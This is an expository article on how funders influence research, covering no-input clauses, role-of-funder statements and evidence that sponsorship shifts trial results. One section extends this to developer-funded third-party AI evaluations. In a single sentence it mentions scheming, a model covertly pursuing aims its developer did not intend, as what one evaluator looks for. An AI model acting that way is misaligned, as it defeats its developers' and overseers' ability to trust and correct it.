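# Sponsor influence and no-input clauses in industry-funded research, with lessons for developer-funded AI evaluation

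## What a no-input clause says and which stages of a study it covers

Companies pay for much of the research on their own products. Drug makers finance trials of their drugs, food companies finance studies of diet, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) bring in outside organisations to test their models. Two thirds of the most highly cited clinical trials published from 2019 to 2022 had industry funding, according to the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the handbook to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. A company in this position is the study's sponsor: it pays, or supplies something the researchers need, and it has a stake in what they find. (Clinical trial protocols use the word differently, as the *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes, for whoever takes overall responsibility for starting and managing the trial. In trials that academics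 initiate, that is often a university.)

To reassure readers, researchers commonly state in the published paper that the funder had no role in the study's design, analysis or publication. Fuller versions add data collection and manuscript preparation. If the statement is true, the funder did not choose the comparison treatment or the patients, its statisticians did not analyze the data, and none of its staff drafted the paper or decided whether it would be published.

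A company that funds a trial but has no input into it gives up a role that most industry funders keep. *Collaboration Between Industry and Academics in Clinical Vaccine, Drug, and Device Trials*, by Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, examined 200 trials published in leading general medical journals between July 2014 and March 2017, all with only industry funding and at least one academic author. According to the trials' papers, the funder took part in the design of 85% of the trials, the statistical analysis of 74% and the reporting of 84%. Academic authors took part in the analysis of only 49%.

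### The clause and the statement

A no-input clause is a term in the funding agreement that gives the sponsor no say in some or all of a study's design, conduct, analysis and publication. The sponsor and researchers sign it before the work begins. A role-of-funder statement appears in the published study and describes what the funder did or did not do. It is not binding, and it is only informative if the authors have described the funder's role correctly.

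A no-input clause in a contract and an accurate no-role statement in a paper can each exist without the other. If a contract lets a company block publication within sixty days of seeing a draft, but the company likes the results and doesn't object, the researchers can write with some justification that the funder had no role in the decision to publish. Yet they did all their work knowing that it could have had one. Another contract might soundly exclude the sponsor from analysis and publication only. A paper that then reports "no role in the study" claims more than the clause covers.

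The trial guidelines try to distinguish a funder's role in a trial from its power over the trial. Under CONSORT, authors should report whether the funder controlled the final decision on any part of the trial, and any steps they took to limit its influence. SPIRIT, the counterpart for trial protocols, has a similar item on the funder's authority. This matters because companies control most of the trials they initiate, often by contract, and limits on publication sometimes sit in a separate agreement, according to the *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. Someone who reads both the paper and the protocol may still not have seen the terms that give the company control or limit publication.

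Some statements are more candid than the standard clause. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *CONSORT 2025 statement* that their funder, a British public research programme, reviewed the design of the study but had no role in the data or the writing. This is more useful to a reader than a blanket denial because it identifies the stage at which the funder was involved.

### Where the wording comes from

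The clause has its present form because medical journals asked for it. In September 2001, the editors of eleven journals, including *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, published a joint declaration, Davidoff and colleagues' *Sponsorship, authorship and accountability* (2001). In 2000, contract research organisations (private firms that run trials for hire) had received 60% of drug companies' research grants in the United States, and academic centres 40%. The editors argued that because the two were competing for business, sponsors could dictate terms that gave researchers little or no say in the design, no access to the raw data and a limited part in interpreting it. Researchers accepted these terms because they knew the sponsor would otherwise find someone else, and the published paper might not show how little power they had had.

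The editors said they would not publish studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They accepted that a sponsor might review a manuscript for a fixed period, for example 30 to 60 days, to allow time to file for patents. They also strengthened the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations nearly 2,000 journals had adopted by 2016. Under the new rule, which accompanies ICMJE's copy of the declaration (2007), authors were to describe the sponsor's role in designing the study, in gathering, analysing and interpreting the data, in writing the paper and in deciding to submit it, or to state that the sponsor had no such involvement. The stock sentence states that the sponsor had no role in any of these stages.

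The list has changed little since. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) has authors declare any restrictions on submitting the report, which replaces the older item on the decision to submit. It also has them declare whether they had access to the data and what kind of access. The latest revision (ICMJE, 2026) changed the guidance on sponsor agreements, data access and the reporting of support. Research agreements should now expressly give authors access to the data, and when academics work with non-academics, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. The annotated ICMJE text (2026) also shows a new "must" in the section on conflicts of interest, which appears to strengthen the older advice that authors "should avoid" agreements that interfere with their access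 to data or their freedom to publish.

ICMJE's text has little force outside its member journals, because the committee has no authority to monitor or enforce how other journals use it. Individual journals write their own instructions. BMJ's *Funding* page keeps the 2001 list almost word for word and adds a disclaimer for authors with ties to the funder. For observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments, the guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* recommends describing which parts of the work the funder took direct responsibility for.

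### Seven stages, and where the sentence stops

These rules concern manuscripts, and their list starts with the design, as a manuscript's methods do, although a study begins earlier. The table lists seven stages at which a sponsor could act and compares each with the usual no-input clause.

| Stage | What a sponsor could do | Does the usual sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Pay for studies on topics that suit it and for none on the others | No |
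| Choice of researchers | Approach a team whose methods and past findings it knows | No |
| Design | Pick the comparison treatment, the dose, the patients or the outcomes | Yes |
| Access to materials and data | Supply the product, hold the database, release a summary in place of the raw data | Mostly no: "data collection" concerns who gathered the data |
| Analysis | Have its own statisticians do the work, or press for a different method | Yes |
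| Writing | Provide a medical writer, edit the draft | Yes, where the sentence mentions the manuscript |
| Publication | Delay the paper or veto it | The decision, yes; a right to read the draft first, usually no |

The sugar industry influenced research by choosing which questions to fund. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* cites internal documents from 1959 to 1971 showing that the industry funded research into a vaccine against tooth decay and into enzymes that break up dental plaque. This work drew attention away from measures to make people eat less sugar. The industry did not need to interfere with any results to achieve this, so a scientist on the vaccine project could have truthfully signed a no-input clause.

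The line between question and design is also less clear than it looks in the table. *Academic vs. industry-sponsored trials* reports that Lathyris and colleagues counted 577 randomised trials involving the 15 companies that had sponsored the most registered trials in 2006, and only 18 compared active treatments from different companies head to head. If a company offers money only for a comparison with a placebo, it has ruled out a comparison with a rival drug before any researcher starts on the design. The company can still say it had "no role in study design", and in a narrow sense that is true.

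Journal editors can do little about either of these early choices. Matheson (2016), in *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing*, reviewed the committee's rules section by section and found that its options are most limited for decisions about which studies to run and whom to recruit as partners, because editors see submissions and not the planning behind them. The main protection there is trial registration, which puts each trial on public record before the first patient enrols and so helps expose trials that companies run but don't publish. It does nothing about trials that nobody funds. Matheson also found that the December 2015 rules didn't require disclosure that a company had started the study or owned the database, and the 2025 list of things to declare still has neither item.

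Ownership of the database affects who can see the data, and access is the stage where the usual no-input clause is easiest to misread. A sponsor with "no role in data collection" may still have supplied the drug, and may even hold the full data set afterwards. Matheson, who has direct working knowledge of the industry, maintains that many academic authors see only a company-prepared summary of the results. This is an insider's observation, not a count, but the new ICMJE wording on data access addresses exactly this practice.

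### Four ways of paying

How much a no-input clause can take away from a sponsor depends on the form in which the support arrives.

An unrestricted gift is money that a company gives to a laboratory or department without naming a study. The company chooses the researchers and can decline to give again, but it has no other formal control over any stage of the research. Sponsored professorships are similar but can have a subject attached. According to *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, two Canadian universities announced research chairs with cannabis company sponsorship in November 2018, a month after Canada legalised cannabis. The topics included the medicinal potential of cannabinoids and the role of cannabis in addressing the opioid crisis. The holder of such a chair may design studies and publish as they please, and still spend years on a question that a cannabis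 company would want studied.

In a grant for a proposed study, the researchers propose a question and design and apply for money. The sponsor chooses among the proposals, so it knows the design before it pays. It may ask for changes before it signs, and it can steer a field through the proposals it rejects. Once the grant is signed, however, the researchers already control the design, analysis, writing and publication, and a no-input clause only has to preserve that control.

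In commissioned work, by contrast, the company has the question and looks for someone to answer it, at a university or a contract research organisation, and the protocol may well come with the offer. A clause can give the researchers control of everything from the design onwards, but the company has, by definition, chosen the question and the researchers. A reader who sees only "funded by" cannot tell a commission from a grant. Matheson objects to the words "funding" and "support" because they hide the fact that the company started the study and owns it.

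In-kind support is help other than money, such as free drugs, equipment, statistical analysis or a medical writer, and it often accompanies one of the other forms. Free drugs leave the stock no-input sentence true, though the researchers now depend on the supplier, while having a company statistician run the analysis makes it false. Salaries fall somewhere between. The ARRIVE guidelines' *Recommended Set*, which covers the reporting of animal research, reprints an example in which the funder's support consisted of an author's salary, followed immediately by a denial that the funder had any role. ICMJE asks authors to report support for a person's time separately from funding of the study, so that readers can at least see such an arrangement.

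There is no agreed amount above which funding from an interested party becomes a problem. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* leaves open whether the degree and type of a funder's influence matter more than commercial funding itself.

### What an outside evaluation of an AI system is

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The developer, the company that builds the model, runs many of these tests itself and describes them in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. Third-party evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test the model or review the developer's safety claims. Two well-known ones are METR, which measures how far models can carry out AI research on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

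A report on such assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that evaluators may repeat the developer's tests, check whether the conclusions follow from the results, or apply their own methods, including trying to break the safeguards as an attacker would. They may also provide expertise the developer lacks, such as in biosecurity, which makes them closer to contractors than to examiners. A holdout set is a batch of test questions that the evaluator keeps from the developer, so that a score reflects performance on unseen material. A redaction right allows the developer to remove non-public information from the evaluator's report.

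The developer is a sponsor in the same sense as a drug company, even when it pays nothing, because an evaluator cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. This in-kind support gives the developer a good deal of control. According to the forum, developers engage evaluators at the times and depths they consider most likely to produce useful results, and an evaluator should receive only the minimum information necessary. An evaluator could truthfully write that the developer had no role in the design, analysis or publication of its tests, even though the developer chose the evaluator, the version of the model and how much of it the evaluator saw.

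## Checking a no-input statement against the record

A no-input statement usually makes several claims, and it is false if any of them is false. A reader can check it by finding out who did the work at each stage of the research and who could have overruled them, using documents written for some purpose other than reassuring readers.

### Where to look

For a clinical trial, the first document to check is the protocol, or trial plan. It often sets out who will hold the database, who will analyse the data, who can stop the trial early and who must see the manuscript before it goes to a journal. A company logo on the cover is a fair sign that the company wrote it. Many journals now post protocols alongside papers. But plans change. If the protocol assigns the analysis to the company and the paper credits a university, the paper may be wrong, or the university may have taken over the analysis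 during the trial.

The registry entry is quicker to read, and few readers know that it covers restrictions on publication. When a sponsor posts results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, it has to declare whether any agreement restricts the lead investigators from discussing or publishing the results, unless those investigators are its own employees. It can report a right to review drafts and hold them back for up to 60 days, the same right for up to 180 days, or some other restriction, which it should describe. If investigators signed different agreements, the entry should reflect the strictest. If authors deny that the funder had any role in the decision to publish, but the registry entry shows that the funder could forbid publication, they need to explain how both can be true.

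The contract would settle most of these questions, but outsiders rarely see one. *Always read the small print*, a study of Coca-Cola's research agreements, relied on freedom of information requests to public institutions in the United States and Canada. The requests produced 87,013 pages of documents, including five agreements. A reviewer or journal editor can also ask the authors for the contract. A refusal proves nothing, but it leaves any claim about control over publication unverified.

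A reader can check the authors' employers in minutes. The ICMJE's rules require every author to approve the final version of a paper, so a company with an employee among the authors has a say over the text, whatever the funding statement says. Older papers and CVs show who used to work for the sponsor. The acknowledgements may name a medical writer or a statistician, and sometimes who paid them. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* includes a sample statement from a trial funded by the drug company Merck. The trial's authors wrote that the funder had a role in everything from design to writing, and they gave the initials and tasks of three employees, so a reader can check each person's role.

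The last place to look is the history of the files. A document's properties may name the person or company that created it, and tracked changes show who edited which passage. Neither is conclusive, since people reuse old templates. Preprint servers and code repositories keep earlier versions, so readers could see that the paper on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, acknowledged OpenAI's support only in a later version.

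All of these records are better at showing that a statement is false than that it is true, because some contact, such as a phone call between a researcher and a sponsor, does not appear in any of them.

### Lancet papers against their protocols

*Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) is the most direct test of such statements. *The Lancet* has required authors to submit their protocol with the paper since July 2002, and it gave the three researchers the protocols of trials it had published in 2008 and 2009. One researcher extracted every passage on data handling, analysis and writing from the protocols and papers, and two categorised the passages independently. Industry had fully funded 81 of the trials. In 69 of these, the company had also taken part in managing or analysing the data. In the other 12, academics seemed to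 have run the trial by themselves.

Those 12 matter most here because their arrangement is the one a no-input clause promises. In four of them, the protocol gave the sponsor a part in the report, but the authors stated in the paper that the sponsor was not involved in writing it. One of these protocols involved the sponsor in the writing, which contradicts the paper. Another required the sponsor to approve the manuscript. An author could argue that approving is not writing, but a reader would want to know that the sponsor had a veto. The other two protocols only entitled the sponsor to review the manuscript, so the authors' statement is defensible in those cases, though not very forthcoming.

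Four more of the 12 trials showed some other sign of the sponsor's influence. Two protocols contained confidentiality clauses, one gave the sponsor a right of review that the paper did not mention, and one allowed the sponsor to stop the trial. So only four of the 12 seemingly independent trials showed no sign of influence. With so few trials, the rates are very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval around 4 in 12 runs from about 10% to 65%.

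Among the 69 sponsored trials, Lundh and colleagues found 11 in which the protocol and paper disagreed about who analysed the data. Only four of the 11 papers inflated the academics' part. Their protocols left the analysis to the sponsor or a contract research organisation alone, but the papers credited academics, either on their own or together with the sponsor. In five other trials, the disagreement was over whether the sponsor or its contractor had done the analysis. In the last two, the protocol specified an independent academic analysis, but the paper disclosed that the sponsor or a contractor had taken part. Some of the 11 disagreements probably reflect honest changes of plan.

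The papers omitted information more often than they contradicted the record. Readers could not tell from the paper who entered the data in 50 of the 69 trials, or who analysed them in another 10. The protocols also gave sponsors powers that the usual role-of-funder statement does not cover. In 40 trials the sponsor could see the data as they came in, and in 24 of those it could stop the trial for a broad range of reasons or for any reason. Academics analysed the data without the company or a contractor in only two trials, and those academics declared that the company had paid them for their contribution.

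The three researchers had the protocols but not the contracts. Ten of the 69 protocols referred to separate agreements about reporting or data ownership, and five more allowed for agreements that would override the protocol. *The Lancet* had received none of these agreements. Such an agreement could expand or reduce the sponsor's powers, so the true number of misleading statements could be higher or lower than the protocols suggest. Lundh and colleagues make a reasonable guess that the sponsor's role was larger than they could show, because sponsors appeared to have written 68 of the 69 protocols and would have had little need to spell out their own tasks.

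### Asking the lead authors

A protocol records what people intended to do, and one way to find out what they did is to ask them. In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018) asked people involved in the 200 industry-funded trials described earlier. According to the final counts from the published papers, the funder was involved in the design of 92% of trials, the analysis of 73% and the reporting of 87%, close to the preliminary figures. Academics helped report the results of 197 trials but helped analyse the results of only 79.

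Only eight of the 200 trials ran from design to publication without involving the funder or a contract research organisation, and in four of these the lead academic had other financial ties to the funder. In ten trials the authors stated that the funder had no role in the data analysis but did not make clear who else was involved, so a contractor may have done it. If the funder hires a firm to run the analysis, the statement "the funder had no role in data analysis" can be true of the funder's own staff and still mislead nearly every reader.

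The researchers then wrote to the lead academic author of every trial, and 80 of them answered questions. Twenty-nine of the 80 reported that academics had the final say on the design. One of the others explained that the company had listened to its academic advisers but had never needed their approval, so in that sense the company had the final say.

Ten of the 80 lead authors said that a company or contractor employee not named in their paper had worked on the analysis or the writing. Seven more described company or contractor involvement in the design, analysis or reporting that their paper did not mention. That makes 17 in total, or about one in five. Five lead authors said that an employee who appeared nowhere in the paper had written the first draft. Another, who was the last author on the paper (usually the senior position), did not know who had drafted it.

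Of the 63 survey respondents who had signed an agreement with the funder, 39 reported that it bound them to confidentiality. Only four of the 63 papers mentioned a confidentiality agreement. In another case, the authors had written that no such agreement existed, but the lead author told the researchers that the data had been under complete embargo until publication.

Lead authors' answers are an imperfect check on their papers. Fifty-three reported that academics alone had drafted the manuscript, yet 27 of their papers credited a contract research organisation with writing assistance. Only 40% of those approached answered the questions, and 67 of the 80 were already working with the funder again or expected to, which gave them some reason to answer favourably. A lead author with a small part in the trial might also not know about a company statistician. Rasmussen and colleagues therefore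 regard 17 as an underestimate, and they are probably right. Most respondents, however, found the collaboration beneficial, just three reported that the funder had delayed publication, and nine reported disagreements, mostly minor. Leaving a statistician unnamed makes the account of who did what inaccurate, but neither study measured whether the results would have been different without that statistician.

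### Silence, and company money one step back

The Lancet trials and the 200 in the survey came from a handful of elite journals. Hakoum, Jouni and colleagues, in *Characteristics of funding of clinical trials*, drew a random sample of 200 trials published in 2015 from a list of 119 core clinical journals. Of these, 171 reported funding. Only 85 of the funded trials described the funder's role, including those that said the funder had none, so about half had no statement to check. Only two papers gave the amount of money.

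In the same study, authors were more likely to describe the funder's role if a company had paid for the trial, which is evidence against reading silence as a sign that a company has something to hide. They were also more likely to describe it if the journal required them to, as only 31% of clinical journals did at the time.

Hakoum and colleagues also checked whether non-profit funders had ties to companies. In 54 cases, a trial report listed a non-profit organisation as a source of money. The researchers searched each organisation's website for partnerships with companies or support from them, and found evidence of such ties for 29. The trial reports disclosed them in three of the 29 cases. Outside their sample, a review that favoured low-energy sweeteners over sugar listed the International Life Sciences Institute as its funder. The institute describes itself as a non-profit working to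 improve human health, and it gets most of its money from companies such as Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Nestlé.

The 26 cases are only leads to follow up, though. A drug company that supports a patient charity has not necessarily paid for the charity's trial, let alone influenced it, and the researchers did not trace the money that far. The authors may not have known about the company's support, and few journals would have asked them. According to *Public health journals’ requirements for authors to disclose funding*, only 18 of the 155 journals that required funding information asked whether a company supported a non-profit funder.

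Some companies publish lists of the researchers they pay, which can be compared with those researchers' papers. In *Coca-Cola*, Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018) checked the "transparency lists" that Coca-Cola released in 2015 and 2016, which named 218 people. They searched a large database of journal articles for papers that acknowledged Coca-Cola's funding and met the company's own criteria for the lists. They found 331 papers by 907 authors, only 42 of whom were on the lists. Part of the gap arises because a grant usually goes to one researcher, while a paper can have a dozen authors. But 152 of the papers had no listed author at all. A researcher's absence from a sponsor's list is therefore very weak evidence that the sponsor didn't pay them.

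### When the emails come out

Correspondence can show things that protocols and registry entries would not record. Coca-Cola put about $6.4 million into the International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment (ISCOLE), which examined ten-year-olds in 12 countries. Of 40 papers from the study, 24 carried some version of the standard no-role statement. In 2016 a consumer group obtained emails between the company and the study's two lead scientists under Louisiana's public records law.

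In March 2012, a Coca-Cola executive told the researchers that the study should not have 13 countries because the company's chief executive hated the number. Later the researchers asked for the executive's views on what to do about Mexico, which was missing its targets. In January 2013, one of the researchers assured the executive that the acknowledgements contained the wording the company wanted, which was the no-role sentence.

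In *Letter to the editors*, Katzmarzyk and Church, the two scientists in question, defended the statement as accurate. They argued that the number of sites came up because it determined the budget, and that their statistician had in any case calculated that the study needed 6,000 children across 12 sites. They said that they alone chose the countries, and that Russia and Thailand, both of which the company had suggested, never took part. They also complained that their critics had published only the emails that suited the case against them. In other emails, the investigators had written about keeping sponsor and researchers apart and had praised the company's hands-off approach. The critics had found no evidence that the company changed the core methods, apart from the total number of sites.

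Katzmarzyk and Church have the stronger case on most points. Nothing in the emails suggests that Coca-Cola was involved with the data or the analysis. But the number of countries is part of the design of a study that compares countries, even if it also affects the budget, so "no role in study design" was a little too broad. A later review of the project's findings, *International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment (ISCOLE)*, has a more careful statement, with one exception for the company's requirement that the study be global. The email record may also be incomplete, because the university moved to a new email system in May 2015 and did not search messages that people had archived or deleted before then.

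### Declared and undeclared ties in social media research

Most tests of no-input statements come from medicine, where checkers can use protocols and registries. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues had neither for *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), and checked authors' declarations of competing interests instead. An author's recent tie to a company does not mean that the company paid for the paper or had any say in it.

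The researchers used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, to select 295 papers on social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. For each author, they listed the years in which the author had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or published with their staff. They took this information from OpenAlex and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and confirmed every funding and employment tie in a separate source. They counted a tie only if it fell within the period for which the journal asks authors to report competing interests: three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

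Authors had declared a competing interest in 13% of the papers. An attentive reader who also checked company affiliations, funding statements and acknowledgements could have spotted a link to industry in 20%. The researchers found links in 49%. Of the 227 papers whose authors had expressly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie to industry.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues used the CVs of academics who had edited the papers to estimate how much public sources miss. Only 14% of the years in which a company had funded one of these editors appeared in the public data. The true share of papers with ties cannot be several times higher, though, and much of the missing money probably went to people already counted as having ties. Over a third of the papers with an academic editor had gone to one with a recent tie to industry, and none of the published papers mentioned it. The researchers have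 not released their data because it would identify individuals, so outsiders cannot recheck particular cases.

In ERR Novaator's *Pea kolmandik ühismeediauuringuid on varjatult seotud tehnoloogiafirmadega*, an Estonian news report on the study, Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden found the scale of the undisclosed ties shocking. He did not think the omissions were necessarily malicious, since norms about conflicts of interest are less settled in the social sciences than in medicine. Chris Chambers, a Cardiff psychologist who edits for five journals, similarly said in Scientific American's *Does Psychology Have a Conflict-of-Interest Problem?* that many researchers don't know what counts as a conflict and, without norms, tend to say nothing.

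Van der Linden and others also objected that the definition of a tie was very strict, because having written a paper with Meta employees was enough. A spokesperson for *Science* said that the journal would not expect authors to disclose such a past collaboration. This is a serious objection to the 49% figure, which would fall without past collaborations, the most common type of tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can partly answer it, because disclosed and undisclosed ties were of much the same types, so authors were not reporting grants and leaving out only co-authorships.

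Weak norms seem to explain much of the pattern. Authors with ten years of industry ties disclosed them in about 58% of their papers, some six percentage points more than authors with a single year, though that difference may be chance. If authors were mainly hiding their most compromising relationships, those with the longest ties should have disclosed least. The figures suggest habit more than concealment, although they cannot rule out concealment in any particular case. Cailin O'Connor, a co-author of the study, told reporters that a single omission would be understandable but that the overall pattern was not.

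Someone checking a paper can't see an undisclosed tie, whether the authors forgot it or hid it. In a field with loose disclosure norms, a statement of "no competing interests" is weak evidence that there are none. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that independent authors replace the stock phrase with a specific denial of funding from, collaboration with or employment by any social media company. Their own declaration is similarly specific. It includes a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018, on which one of them was senior personnel but from which he took no money, and conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for.

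## Estimating how far sponsorship shifts results

Sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices tend to reach different results from independent ones, so an inaccurate account of the funder's role matters more. Researchers have measured this gap many times, but it is harder to work out how much of it comes from sponsors' influence and how much from what they choose to test.

### The Cochrane review

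The usual starting point is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical evidence. Lundh also led the study of *Lancet* protocols. The review covers 75 papers, each of which compared the results of drug or device studies by who paid for them. Together, these papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

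Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies. This figure is a risk ratio, the frequency of an outcome in one group divided by its frequency in another. If 50 out of 100 studies without industry sponsorship favoured the product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The ratio does not measure the size of a product's effect. Nineteen of the papers compared effect sizes, but their findings varied, and they reported the data too differently for the reviewers to combine.

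| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

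The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. They describe the harms results as similar in sponsored and independent studies, but "unknown" would be a fairer description. The estimate comes from only four papers, and its interval is so wide that sponsored studies might have reported reassuring findings a third less often than independent ones, or nearly three times as often.

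Conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones. If conclusions agreed with results in 90% of independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 would mean they agreed in about 75% of sponsored studies. Readers can partly protect themselves by reading the results before the authors' interpretation.

The rest of the gap is harder to address because the standard checks do not detect it. Reviewers of trials routinely ask how the researchers randomised patients, whether anyone could foresee the next patient's treatment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported only some of their outcomes. The Cochrane review found no difference between sponsored and other studies on any of these points. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who received which treatment. These checks test whether a comparison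 was fair once someone had chosen it. A trial can pass them all with a weak comparison treatment, and they won't reveal a second trial that the company never published.

The size of the gap has been fairly stable. According to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the 2012 edition of the same review put the risk ratio for positive outcomes at 1.32. An earlier review by an overlapping team, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), gave an odds ratio of 4.05, which is on a different scale. Odds are the number of favourable results divided by the number of unfavourable ones. If 70% of independent studies are favourable, multiplying their odds by four gives about 90%, a risk ratio of 1.29. If 50% are favourable, it gives 80%, a risk ratio of 1.6.

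Cochrane still lists the 2017 edition as current. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2018) repeated its figures in a journal article with the same title, without newer data. The review's searches ended in 2015, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed since.

### Better products and easier comparisons

A gap of this kind can arise without sponsor influence. Companies drop many drugs after disappointing early tests and pay for large trials of the ones they expect to work. If the drugs in sponsored trials are better on average, even unbiased trials will favour them more often.

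Sponsors also ask different questions. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most of the industry-funded ones compared the product with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. It is easier to beat a placebo than a rival's best drug, so sponsored trials can favour the product more often even if each one reports its results accurately.

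Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing trials only within the same meta-analysis, which combines trials of the same treatment for the same condition that someone has already judged similar enough to pool. They check whether the commercially funded trials show a larger benefit than the others and express the result as a ratio of odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the commercially funded trials made the treatment look better.

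*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies of this type, covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials, and found a ratio of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.06). Commercial funding may therefore have exaggerated benefits slightly, or not at all. A larger project, COMFIT, has assembled 554 meta-analyses with 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) reported a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), based on about a fifth of the data. The researchers had no funding information for 35% of the COMFIT trials, which could make a real difference harder to detect.

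Some medical fields show no clear gap. In cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found a ratio of 1.01, but industry had funded 88% of the trials, which left few others for comparison. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies of surgical research. Five found that sponsored studies had more positive outcomes, and six found no association. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, so the split may be due more to the samples than to surgery.

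These results can be compatible with the 1.27 in the Cochrane review, even though they look much weaker. Whether a trial counts as favourable depends on a threshold, usually statistical significance. If many trials fall close to the threshold, a small increase in the measured benefit will move many of them over it.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the following years paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them. Three other trials comparing the two drugs had other funders, and Effexor came out ahead in one.

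*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom 2024, *Journal of Political Economy*) turned this kind of comparison into a general method, using 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For each pair of treatments, Oostrom compared how far a drug outperformed the other treatment when its manufacturer was involved in the trial and when it wasn't. Because the pair is the same in both cases, a better drug or a weaker comparator can't explain the difference.

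In placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine with the manufacturer's involvement, for example, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, against 31% on the placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In trials without the manufacturer's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The estimated effect of sponsorship for this comparison is the difference between the two leads, 14 points.

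Across all the pairs, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread) more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved. That is about half of the 0.35 by which treatments, on average, beat the placebo or the weakest treatment in their trial, although 0.17 is small in most contexts. A sponsored drug was also more likely to be the best in its trial, by 28 percentage points on a base of 39%. Oostrom also confirmed both suspicions about the raw gap. The pairing matters because companies fund trials of more effective drugs and test them against weaker competitors.

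The 0.17 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.27. Weighting each trial by its number of patients lowers the estimate to 0.10, which suggests that smaller trials produce much of the effect. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate is 0.09, which could be due to chance.

The effect also depends on who the alternative funder was. Oostrom found an effect of 0.25 for pairs where rival companies had paid for all the trials, and 0.16 for pairs with at least one trial that no manufacturer had sponsored. This makes sense because rivals have opposite interests, while a public funder has no favourite. The lower figure is the better guide to what would happen if a neutral party took over a company's trial.

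Oostrom then looked for the cause of the effect, and trial design seemed to explain little of it. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair were similar in length, size, dosage and illness severity, and adjusting for these and other characteristics left the estimate at 0.16. In a separate calculation, observable design accounted for 4% of the effect, but the confidence interval runs from -38% to 45%, so design could still account for nearly half. The data also omitted factors that might matter, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

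Selective publication appeared to explain much more. Trials were more likely to be published when the sponsored drug did well, but the performance of unsponsored drugs made hardly any difference. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and including them cut the effect by 20%. Many more trials presumably never surfaced. The effect would shrink by about 90% if there were about four such trials for every one in the data and they resembled the 77. Oostrom got this figure by counting each unpublished trial 19 times, and describes the calculation as back-of-the-envelope. The evidence for selective publication is good, but the 90% is a rough guess. A large role for selective publication does fit with the finding that the effect was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require preregistration.

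If selective publication is the main cause, the researchers on a sponsored trial may have run it properly and reported it honestly. The distortion would then come from which trials reached the journals, which is hard to detect by judging a single paper.

### When each company's drug wins

The best-known demonstration of the problem is *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). Heres, Davis and colleagues collected head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and replaced the drug names in 30 abstracts from company-funded trials with "Drug A" and "Drug B". Two physicians who did not know who had funded each trial then judged which drug each abstract favoured.

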